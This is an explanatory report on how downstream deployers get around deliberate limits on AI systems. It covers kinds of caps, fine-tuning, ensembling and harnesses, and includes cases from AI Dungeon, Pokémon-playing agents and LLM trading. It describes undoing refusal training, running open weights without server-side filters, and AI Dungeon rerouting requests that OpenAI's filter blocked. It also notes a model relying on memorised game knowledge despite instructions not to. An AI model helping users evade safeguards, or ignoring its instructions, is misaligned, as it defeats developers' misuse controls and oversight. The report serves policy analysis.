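# How downstream deployers push deliberately limited AI systems past their intended capability

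## What a capped AI system is and why its users want more from it

A capped AI system is one whose developer has deliberately limited what it can do or what people may use it for. A developer might leave certain scientific papers out of a model's training data, train a chatbot to decline questions about chemical weapons, run a filter on its servers that blocks some requests, or prohibit surveillance in the software's licence. Most such limits exist to prevent misuse, but some exist to comply with a law or protect the developer's reputation.

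The developer is rarely the last organisation to handle the system. An upstream developer trains and releases the original model, today most often a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Downstream deployers, including banks, hospitals, game studios, ministries and hobbyists, then use the model in a product, service or institution. Deployers who change the model itself are downstream modifiers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a large and growing number of modifiers, from individuals to big corporations. It explains that they exist because the company that trains a general model is unlikely to have the capacity or the specialist knowledge to adapt it to every trade.

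A developer sets one limit for every customer and takes the blame if any of them does harm, while a deployer earns more by doing its own task better. For example, a security firm that tests its clients' networks by attacking them loses work when a chatbot refuses to discuss attacks, even though the firm means no harm. Williams and colleagues note that someone who modifies a system can raise the risk deliberately, by evading a safeguard, or accidentally, by making a legitimate improvement that also serves a harmful use.

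### Four kinds of cap

How long a limit lasts depends on where the developer put it and how the developer released the model. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and customers send it requests and get answers. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter.

The most thorough way to cap a model is to prevent it from learning a skill at all. Developers do this mainly by data filtering, which means leaving material on a subject out of training. The model then has little of the skill for anyone to unlock, so anyone who wants it has to supply both the missing material and the training. How much of each they need depends partly on what the model learned from related subjects.

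When a skill is suppressed, the model has learned the subject but the developer has then trained it to refuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to advise on acquiring chemical weapons, and point out that a downstream modifier could override that training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) helps to explain why this cap is weaker than one made by filtering the training data. It separates further training that makes behaviour already within a model's reach more reliable from further training that extends the reach. Undoing a refusal normally takes only the first kind, whereas filling a gap left by data filtering means giving the model something it did not have.

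A server-side block is a program, separate from the model, that reads each request or answer and stops those in a forbidden category. A customer with only an account cannot switch it off. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of adapting a trained model by criteria including what each one changes and how long the change lasts. It excludes moderation filters and output guardrails because they constrain the output without modifying the model. For the same reason, the block is not included in the weights, so someone who runs them on their own machine is not subject to it.

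When a licence or contract forbids a use, the system is still fully able to do it, and the ban relies on the threat of a closed account or a lawsuit.

| Kind of cap | Who controls it while the model is hosted | Who controls it once others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Skill never learned | The developer, though a customer can supply some missing facts in the request | The holder, who must find the data and pay for the training |
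| Skill suppressed after training | The developer, who also decides whether customers may fine-tune | The holder, who can retrain the model |
| Request blocked on the server | The developer or the partner that runs the servers | The holder, who decides whether to run any filter at all |
| Use forbidden by licence or contract | The developer, who can watch usage and close accounts | The holder in practice; the developer must discover the breach and go to court |

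Developers often combine several of these limits in one product, and a hosted service can have all four. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the server block, and the developer has very little means of enforcing the licence.

### Weaknesses that nobody intended

An AI system is capped only if its developer chose to limit what it can do and meant the limit to hold. A small, cheap model that fails at hard mathematics is not capped, because its developer would have welcomed a better score but did not pay for one. A deployer who raises that score by adding a calculator is making an ordinary improvement rather than exceeding a cap, and no one upstream has reason to object.

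Deployers use the same techniques for ordinary improvement and for pushing a system past a deliberate limit, so the two are easy to confuse. A single project can also do both. For example, a company that trains a model to write better software may also make it better at breaking software, a skill the developer had tried to limit. Almost all measurements of the size of the gains come from ordinary improvement, on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) where no developer was restricting the model's abilities. The later cases include both kinds, and it matters which kind each one is, because a large gain on an unrestricted task does not prove that anyone broke through a limit.

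### Fine-tuning, ensembling and tooling

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The modifier collects examples of the desired work or sets up a way to score answers. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far it falls short and slightly adjusts the weights to make a better output more likely next time. After many rounds, the modifier tests the result on examples held back from training. Some methods adjust every weight, while cheaper ones train only a small add-on. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a review of the field by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), puts the computing cost of fine-tuning at typically under 1% of that of the original training, and sometimes under 0.01%. Labour is an additional cost.

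Ensembling combines several attempts, or several models, to get a better answer than one attempt gives. The deployer runs the same task many times and picks one of the answers. The improvement depends on how the deployer picks, which can be by majority vote, by a score from another model trained to recognise good answers, or by an outside test such as running the generated code.

Tooling, also called a scaffold or harness, is software around a model. The harness gives the model a task and a list of allowed actions, such as searching the web or running code. The model outputs a request for an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. The harness can also keep notes, check the format of answers, or do parts of the task itself.

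A good harness can greatly improve a weaker model's performance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini on four tests of reasoning about what other people believe. The builders saw 5% of the questions. The best harness raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing its weights. A stronger target model gained less. Most of the weaker model's gain came from moving unstable reasoning into ordinary program code and enforcing strict answer formats. On one of the four tests, the builders found that fixed rules could produce the answers, so part of the improvement came from the harness rather than the model.

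Other evidence on tooling is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one harness and 34% under another, and o4-mini's score moved by nearly 48 points. In a pre-registered experiment, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three harnesses on general-assistant tasks and found a gap of up to 28 percentage points for a single model, Claude Opus 4.7. The gap is 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are included, and one of the three harnesses had a different set of tools. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness, but they were not reliably so.

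However, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks under three harnesses and found that the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in results. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) found something similar in machine-learning engineering. Letting a model read files and run its own code had by far the largest effect of anything tested. Elaborate systems of search trees and cooperating agents gave no significant advantage over one long session with a few simple tools, at least with frontier models.

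These results conflict less than they seem to. All three of the harnesses that Dan and colleagues compared already gave the model a command line, and two of the three models solved about 96% or more of the tasks with each harness, so the choice of harness could make little difference to their scores. Earlier coding scores, which *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gathered from published reports, fit this explanation. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. Basic access to tools improves results a lot, but refining the harness adds much less once developers have trained their models to use tools. A bad match between model and harness can still ruin a good model's performance, though, and Starace's experiment is a reason not to assume that the problem goes away with scale.

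### Gains that do not come from a better model

All three routes produce what Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, call non-model gains, meaning improvements in capability that do not come from a better base model. *Position* divides these gains by source. Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model is in use, either on one longer chain of work or on many parallel attempts. Systems gain comes from additions made after the developer's standard training, such as narrow fine-tuning, scaffolds and tools. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer never had, such as classified data, unpublished software flaws or specialised hardware.

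Ensembling therefore belongs under inference gain, and fine-tuning and tooling under systems gain. Asset gain uses the same techniques as the other kinds. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on secret records uses the same method as a bookshop that fine-tunes one on its catalogue, but only the ministry's result is beyond what the developer could have tested in advance. This matters for developers who try to establish before release the most that others could get out of a model. Goemans and colleagues argue that such testing cannot anticipate every later use.

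They also address an obvious objection, that the base model still limits what the system can do. Many of the best-known demonstrations of systems gain did use models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can reach a dangerous level as cheaper models improve, even if the maximum capability stays the same. They thereby concede that non-model gains chiefly widen access to abilities that stronger models already have, though that is bad enough for someone trying to enforce a cap on a weaker model.

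A ten-point rise on one benchmark is hard to compare with a ten-point rise on another. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for measuring gains from enhancements, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers add an enhancement to a model trained with an amount of computation C and record the new score. They then estimate the computation C′ that training would have needed to reach that score without the enhancement. The gain is the ratio C′/C.

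The review's clearest example comes from school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy, trained to judge solutions, chose the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have. Training the judge took only about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much as before. Most of the techniques reviewed gave improvements equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase in training computation, and some to more than a 20-fold increase.

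These figures reflect the time when they were estimated. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had low confidence in any single estimate, and rejected some of their own results as implausible, including one above a million. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a model as useful overall as one trained with five times the compute, because most enhancements help only with particular tasks.

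In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated a gain of similar magnitude from one very broad enhancement, training models to work through a problem at length before answering. The central estimate was a factor of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100, and roughly half of the gain came from the longer thinking itself. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. This gain came from developers, however, and it leaves deployers less to add. Users in 2023 could improve a model's answers by telling it to think step by step, but current models are already trained to do so. Together with the results on harnesses, this suggests that the multipliers of 2023 overstate what a deployer can now add to a leading model, though a deployer with an older or smaller model may still gain on that scale. Outsiders can easily overlook the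 gains that deployers still make, because training records don't show them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, makes this criticism of rules that sort models by training computation, as the European Union's do, and cites OpenAI's o3, which scored much higher with tools than without.

### Ten attempts and a checker

The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows where a deployer should expect most. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 20% of attempts. It fails with probability 0.8. If ten attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and so at least one succeeds with probability

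1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If a model answers correctly one time in five, a deployer who samples ten independent answers and can reliably recognise a correct one will get a correct answer 89% of the time, without changing the model.

The gain from repeated attempts depends heavily on both assumptions. Independence matters because a score of 20% may mean that the model has a one-in-five chance on every task, or that it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the latter case, ten attempts still give 20%. If it has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and none on the other half, ten attempts give about 50%. Repetition helps when a skill is weak or unreliable, but no number of attempts helps when the chance of success is zero, as it may be for a skill that data filtering kept out of the model entirely.

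Using several different models mostly fails to restore independence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a group of models on multiple-choice legal questions. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Buying from different suppliers doesn't help much either. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs of models agreed on wrong answers about 10 points more often than chance if they shared a training lineage and nearly 12 points more often if they did not.

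The mathematics of voting explains why numbers do not cure this. If n voters have errors with correlation γ, their vote share is only as steady as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a correlation of 0.1, at which a thousand voters are worth about ten. The same analysis contains a consolation. If the shared causes of error never push the group below an even chance of being right, a large enough majority still converges on the truth. Where they do, some error remains at any size, a result that *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also reaches, with a model it calibrates on the votes of 28 language models.

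The checker matters just as much. Without one, a deployer who picks at random among ten answers succeeds only 20% of the time. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the deployer submits the first answer it accepts. The success rate drops from 89% to 69%, and even unlimited attempts would not raise it above 71%. If the checker accepts half of the wrong answers, the success rate with ten attempts is 33%.

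Brilliantov and colleagues had a model make independent attempts at machine-learning problems and then choose among them by its own validation scores. The result was 6.8 percentile points lower than perfect selection from the same attempts would have achieved. In a broader UK AI Security Institute study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers, and in only some runs told them whether each answer was correct. Resubmission helped on every benchmark where they tested it, and this feedback mattered most for expert-knowledge questions and software repair. Only the software result carries over easily to real deployers, who can run tests on code but have no one to tell them whether an answer to an expert-knowledge question is correct.

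Checking also helps in fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model trained on programming solutions from a larger one. The small model's success rate rose by 14 points with unchecked solutions, and by about 31 when a program had run the solutions and kept only those that worked.

Fields where results are easy to check reliably should gain most, such as software with good tests, mathematics with a proof checker, and games with scores. Legal advice and long-range judgement should gain least. Epoch AI saw roughly this pattern in reasoning models, with large improvements in mathematics and hardly any in creative writing, although some open-ended tasks did not fit. The pattern is awkward for capped systems because an attempt to break into a computer is also easy to check, since it either works or fails. Biological designs are harder to check because they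 usually need laboratory testing.

### The deployer's choice

Whether a deployer goes past a limit depends on more than whether it can. The following comparison is this report's own device, a rough one, for keeping track of the considerations in each case. Let V be the value to the deployer of the extra performance, E the cost of the enhancement, P the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the loss that follows), and S the full cost of switching to a rival model without the limit. If the rival would deliver the same extra performance, then:

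- the deployer stays within the limit when V is smaller than both E + P and S;
- it enhances the capped system when E + P is smaller than both V and S;
- it switches when S is smaller than both V and E + P.

Suppose a company would gain $100,000 from better performance. Enhancing the capped system costs $20,000 and carries a one-in-ten chance of detection, which would lose the company a $300,000 contract, so the expected penalty, P, is $30,000. Switching to a rival's system costs $60,000. The company enhances, because that costs only $50,000 in total. If the developer then improves its monitoring and doubles the chance of detection, the total cost of enhancement rises to $80,000. The company switches, so the developer loses a customer without preventing it from getting the capability.

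A developer can raise E by making a cap harder to undo, which for someone who holds the weights means making the model more tamper-resistant. The developer can raise P by monitoring usage and enforcing its terms. It has little influence over S, which depends on what competitors release and what they charge. S has been falling in some areas. Goemans and colleagues note that extra computation at the time of use can shrink the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, and conclude that malicious users may choose an open-weight model instead of trying to defeat a proprietary model's safeguards. The same reasoning applies to users with harmless aims.

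Which term matters most depends on the kind of cap. For a skill the model never learned, E is the main obstacle. For a use that a licence forbids, E is zero and P is the only obstacle. For ordinary improvement, P is zero, and the deployer only has to decide whether the gain is worth the money. The comparison leaves out conscience, public embarrassment and ignorance of the rules, all of which keep some deployers within limits they would profit from breaking. It also assumes that the deployer knows V beforehand, but published benchmark gains are often a poor guide to what an enhancement will earn in a particular business.

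## Games: a filtered storytelling service and tools that help models finish games

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched it in December 2019 with a model from OpenAI, and Utah Business reported that the game had over a million players within two months. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a stronger commercial model, GPT-3. OpenAI presented the game in its marketing materials as an example of what its technology could do, according to *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021), a report for Wired.

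GPT-3 was a hosted model, so the game depended on OpenAI's permission. Some players had found uses that OpenAI did not advertise. One veteran player told Simonite, in an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the new model was far better at storytelling and noticeably more creative with sexually explicit themes. In 2020 Latitude tried a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect", but dropped it.

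### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit depictions of the sexual exploitation of children. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it agreed with the ban but disliked both ways of complying. It could build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also excluded sex in general and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude saw a real risk that OpenAI would shut the game down. It built its own filter and released it as a test in late April 2021. In the accompanying statement, quoted by Screen Rant (2021), Latitude promised both freedom of thought and "zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors".

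The filter worked badly. TechSpot reported that it blocked the sentence "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", which suggests that it reacted to phrases about age with little regard for what they described. Latitude later admitted that false positives hindered even players who understood the policy. One player asked on Twitter whether the company was reading private stories. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that this was not one of the difficult moderation decisions.

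In mid-August Latitude announced a compromise, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would pass the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping, and only Latitude's narrower content rules would apply. OpenAI had agreed to this early form of fallback. Latitude acknowledged that the rerouting caused new problems for the affected players. OpenAI's limit on GPT-3 stayed in place, but it no longer determined what players could do in the game.

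### Where the players went

By August the players could also use the storytelling service NovelAI, which dates the first release of its Sigurd model to 16 June 2021, about seven weeks after AI Dungeon's filter. Sigurd is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters from the volunteer research group EleutherAI. Because NovelAI had the weights, no upstream developer could switch the service off or make it install a filter. According to CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied its computing, NovelAI let players load their old story files at launch and carry on with the same characters. CoreWeave counted 40,000 NovelAI users after three months.

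These players accepted a weaker model. A comparison quoted on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT-3's free alternative GPT-Neo*, found that EleutherAI's earlier model, GPT-Neo, beat the smallest GPT-3 on some tests of common sense. The largest GPT-3, with about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-Neo, comfortably beat it on all of them. GPT-J was bigger than GPT-Neo, but still only about a thirtieth of the size of the largest GPT-3.

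The main response to the cap was to switch away from the capped system. NovelAI did enhance a model, but that model had no filter. Latitude could not risk defying OpenAI, because the penalty was losing the model its game ran on. The import feature made switching easy for players.

The number of players who switched is less certain. CoreWeave's figure of 40,000 comes from a promotional post about a customer, and it doesn't show how many of them had played AI Dungeon before. It is also small compared with the million players AI Dungeon attracted in its first weeks. The app-store rating is better evidence that players were angry than that they left.

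OpenAI could have foreseen much of this. It had advertised the game, and players were writing adult stories with GPT-3 long before the policy changed. EleutherAI had also been working publicly on its own large language model since 2020. The timing was harder to predict, since EleutherAI's GPT-J came out only weeks after the dispute. OpenAI could refuse to serve the prohibited stories, but it could not stop another company from serving them. It could have given Latitude more time, and a better filter would have given people with harmless stories less reason to leave.

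### Role-play on open-weight models

Demand for this kind of storytelling has lasted. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming for 15–20%. Across all models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games and about 15% under adult content.

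Proprietary models' share of role-play tokens also fell during 2025, from about 70% in May to 42% late in the year, while the share of open-weight models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the appeal of open models partly to weaker content filters. Their data cannot confirm this, because they never saw what anyone wrote. Price is another plausible explanation, since they place role-play among the high-volume uses for which customers pay little.

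The sample has other limits. A classifier categorized about 0.25% of prompts and responses, all from customers who had agreed to share data in exchange for a discount. The category figures begin in May 2025. A long story also counts for more than a short question, since each new turn usually resends the earlier text. OpenRouter has no data on models that people run on their own machines, which someone avoiding filters might well prefer. But its customers choose their own models, so they probably use open-weight ones more than the general public does. The 52% is therefore good evidence that role-play is a major use of open-weight models, but not an estimate of its share worldwide.

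### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

This section includes the public Pokémon runs because they measure what tooling adds to a model, although nobody exceeded a deliberate cap in them. Neither Anthropic nor Google had tried to prevent its models from playing games, and Anthropic itself promoted the challenge when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

The early Pokémon games are role-playing games where the player explores a large map, trains creatures for battle and collects badges by beating gym leaders. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, streamed Claude's attempt at *Pokémon Red*. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, then began a similar stream of Gemini playing the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue*. Each wrote his own harness. Bradshaw (2025) compared the two harnesses that April in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. The Decoder gave further details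 of Gemini's harness, and the blogger qingze gave further details of Claude's in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*.

| What the harness supplied | Claude, 2025 | Gemini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Screenshot with a coordinate grid, and data from the game's memory | Screenshot with more detailed labels, and data from the game's memory |
| Map | Only the current screen | Text map of the areas explored so far |
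| Navigation | Tool that walks to a chosen spot on the screen | Helper that plans routes across any explored area |
| Memory | Notes that the model maintained | Summaries about every 100 actions |
| Helper agents | A second Claude that reviewed the notes | One for routes and one for boulder puzzles, both running on Gemini |

In April 2025 Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude, after about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000. Bradshaw declined to conclude that Gemini was the better player. Both models read the game's screens poorly, so the text map gave Gemini a large advantage. Gemini could also use a route planner to cross half a map in one go, whereas Claude had to work out for itself how to get around walls that extended off the screen. Zhang also changed the harness during the run. He added the route planner on 14 April, and with it Gemini got through a maze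 it had previously failed to complete. Zhang said that his stream was not evidence that Gemini played better, and on his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he asked viewers not to treat the two streams as a serious competition.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* in May 2025. Claude finished *Red* a year later, with Opus 4.7. By then Hershey had given Claude tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and had removed the reviewer and some visual hints. The year between the two completions therefore reflects differences in both model and harness, and even Claude's own runs are not strictly comparable with each other. The projects also used different units of measurement. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in 406 hours and GPT-5 in 6,470 steps, and conclude that such results cannot separate the model's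 contribution from the harness's.

### Tests that hold the model fixed

To measure what a harness adds, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only the tools. In the PokeAgent competition, where the task was to reach and beat the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald*, leading models without a harness made effectively no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. With the organisers' harness, which included route planning and helper agents, models from several companies completed the task. A harness has to suit the task as well as the model. Some of the same models failed in harnesses designed for programming, which had tools and memory, because they lost track of where they were in the game.

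*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Three Gemini models each had 24 hours to play *Emerald* up to the third gym, a stretch divided into 31 milestones. The plain harness supplied screenshots, buttons and a text map of the visible area, with no memory or helpers. With the other harness, the model periodically reviewed its recent play and rewrote its own instructions, notes, helper agents and small programs.

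With the plain harness, the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 98% of the milestones for a median of $215. With the self-improving harness, it reached all of them for $130. The mid-sized Flash model improved only from 77% to 80% in its best variant, and its cost rose from $30 to $42. The smallest, Flash-Lite, fell from 20% with the plain harness to between 3% and 13% with the richer ones, at the same cost or more. It was not capable enough to build useful tools or use the ones it had.

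The 98% looks inconsistent with the near-zero scores of models that had no harness. The text map probably explains much of the difference, since the plain harness generated it from the game's memory to make up for the models' poor vision. Even a harness that researchers call minimal may supply a large part of the information a model would otherwise have to get from the screen.

Even a capable model can build itself a bad tool. In an earlier run, Gemini deleted a working menu tool, wrote a replacement and then called it in the wrong format. It was stuck in a loop for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours. A Princeton thesis, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), tested five harnesses on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that the ones the model developed itself matched or beat an expert's design through about 80% of the benchmark.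 Reusing a finished harness sped up the early game by up to 20%, but the model did worse in the harder parts if it could not keep revising the harness.

The effect of a harness is easier to isolate in simpler games. *AutoHarness* (2026) reports scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 16 single-player text games, with and without a harness, which is a program written to help the model. The harness raised the score in nine games, lowered it in one and made no difference in six, where the model already had full marks. The average rose from 0.67 to 0.74, slightly above the 0.71 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own. A program that played the games without consulting any model averaged 0.87.

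At that point the tool has replaced the model. The winning team in the PokeAgent competition similarly used a language model to break the route into subgoals and write scripts for them, then trained small neural networks on the results. Its system finished in about 40 minutes, compared with 89 minutes for the fastest entry that relied on a language model throughout.

Tooling can also put a small model ahead of a much larger one. In *PokéChamp* (2025), a program that searched through possible moves helped an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters win 64% of its Pokémon battles against the best earlier language-model player, which used GPT-4o.

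### How much the tools still matter

By 2026 the best models needed far less help. Anthropic announced in June that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, with no map, navigation aid or data from the game's memory. In July qingze built a harness that gave Fable 5 only screenshots, buttons and notes, and the model won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40. This supports Anthropic's result for the opening of the game, but qingze stopped the run soon afterwards.

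The logs also showed the model using facts it had not yet seen on the screen. It wrote down the details of an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it, despite instructions not to rely on memories of Pokémon. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that an agent using Gemini 3.6 Flash passed several milestones in *Pokémon Red* but, with the same harness, never left the first town in *Pokémon Brown*, a little-known fan-made game. Training on walkthroughs can partly substitute for a map, so a result from a famous game may overstate what the same model and tools would achieve in an unfamiliar one.

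Finishing a game also doesn't mean playing it well. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 needed about four times as many frames of game time as the human record to win the first badge in *Blue*. GPT-5.6 Sol took about seven times as many, Grok 4.6 took nearly twelve, and the open-weight Kimi K3 never won the badge.

Google could have foreseen in 2025 that tools would help Gemini, since a short trial would have shown that the model had trouble reading the screen and remembering where it had been. The size of the effect would have been harder to predict. Zhang and his collaborators refined their harnesses over thousands of hours of play, watching for failures and fixing them, which is more work than a developer is likely to do for one game before a release. In a trial with bare screenshots, the model would have seemed barely able to leave the first room, yet an outsider got it to the end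 of the game within weeks. If Google had been trying to limit that skill, the trial would have falsely reassured the company.

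## Trading: agents, ensembles and fine-tuned models built on general-purpose AI

Start-ups and private investors now let general-purpose language models decide what to buy and sell, and some let them place the orders. Large trading firms have been more cautious. In June 2026 they still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a speech by Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026). The limits set by the models' developers are contractual and concern who may receive financial advice from a model and who must check its decisions. The developers have not tried to make the models worse at trading.

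### What the developers' terms require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include "financial activities and credit", and the actions include transactions.

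Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* covers any "personalized recommendation to buy, sell, hold, or allocate among specific investment products". A qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it before a customer receives it or anyone acts on it. The customer must also be told that AI produced it. The policy exempts general explanations of investing, internal research, and business operations that do not advise or make decisions about a particular person.

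These terms are much clearer for a company that advises customers than for people who trade for themselves. A fund that trades its own capital doesn't advise anyone, so Anthropic's exemption for business operations appears to cover it. OpenAI's rule applies to transactions that "materially affect" a person's important interests, but OpenAI doesn't say how large a trade must be to do so. Anthropic wants the review to be meaningful, but neither company says whether one person may approve a thousand orders at once.

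When OpenAI adopted a similar rule on licensed advice in October 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson pointed out that users could still ask the model financial questions, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. People who trade their own money therefore face little risk from such a rule if they push a model further, and those who use an open-weight model are not bound by OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. It is less clear whether they gain anything by doing so.

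### Three ways to build a trader

Developers began by fine-tuning general language models on financial text, as in FinGPT, an open-source project from 2023. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) traces the field from such models to single agents with memory and tools, and then to teams of agents. Developers have since begun to train models on trading decisions, which require more than understanding financial news. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), Barton, Constantakis and colleagues describe a model that their company, DX Research Group, fine-tuned on 41,203 recorded turns by its trading agents. The model's score on an internal test improved from 119 to 96 (lower is better), but Barton and colleagues do not claim that it makes money.

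Ensembles in this field usually consist of role-playing agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes TradingAgents, a framework from December 2024 that imitates how people in a trading firm work together. Its agents take roles such as analyst, trader and risk manager. The system built by Zhao, Fu and colleagues in *LiveMACE* (2026) has a manager agent with no market data of its own, which requests prices and the current portfolio from a second agent. The manager can also request news, calculations or an argument against the trade from other agents. It then writes a plan, and a separate agent places the orders. The same model serves as the manager and all the specialists, so their mistakes are probably far from independent.

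At set times, the harness supplies the model with prices, indicators and news, and it passes the model's orders to a broker or a simulator. Small faults in this loop can be expensive. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulated accounts, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed a trade and checked its positions before they had updated. It treated the order as delayed and repeated it several times, and the researchers had to discard the run.

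### Trading live

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, in which the AI lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money on 18 October 2025. They traded on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models received only numerical data and no human intervened.

By 3 November Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The others had lost heavily: Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,445, Grok $4,208 and GPT-5 $4,126. The six accounts together had lost nearly 30%, and an account that simply held cash would have beaten four of them. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that language models handle numerical series poorly, "but that's all the context we gave them", as quoted in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying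 To Trade Crypto*. (ForkLog's balance implies a loss of 59%.)

The next round suggests that the ranking meant little. Grok 4.20 won that round with a return of 12.11% in two weeks, according to the news site Aigazine. Soon after the round ended on 3 December, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the only models to make money in the first round, were each down about 40%. The following spring, Grok 4.20 had the worst return of five models in the basic version of Zhao and colleagues' test.

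Barton and colleagues report on far more accounts. For 21 days in February and March 2026, users funded 3,505 agents with real cryptocurrency to trade memecoins, tokens whose price depends mainly on their popularity. Each agent ran on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its value. But in total, users withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited, which suggests that larger accounts lost less.

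Fees probably explain much of this. Each token swap cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling left 0.977², or about 95.5%, of the money. Fifteen round trips with the whole balance would halve an account even if prices never moved.

The company's second group of agents traded on Hyperliquid from June 2026, mostly with simulated money. They lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 with no fee, so most of the loss did not come from fees. In a four-day comparison in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human retail traders on the exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders.

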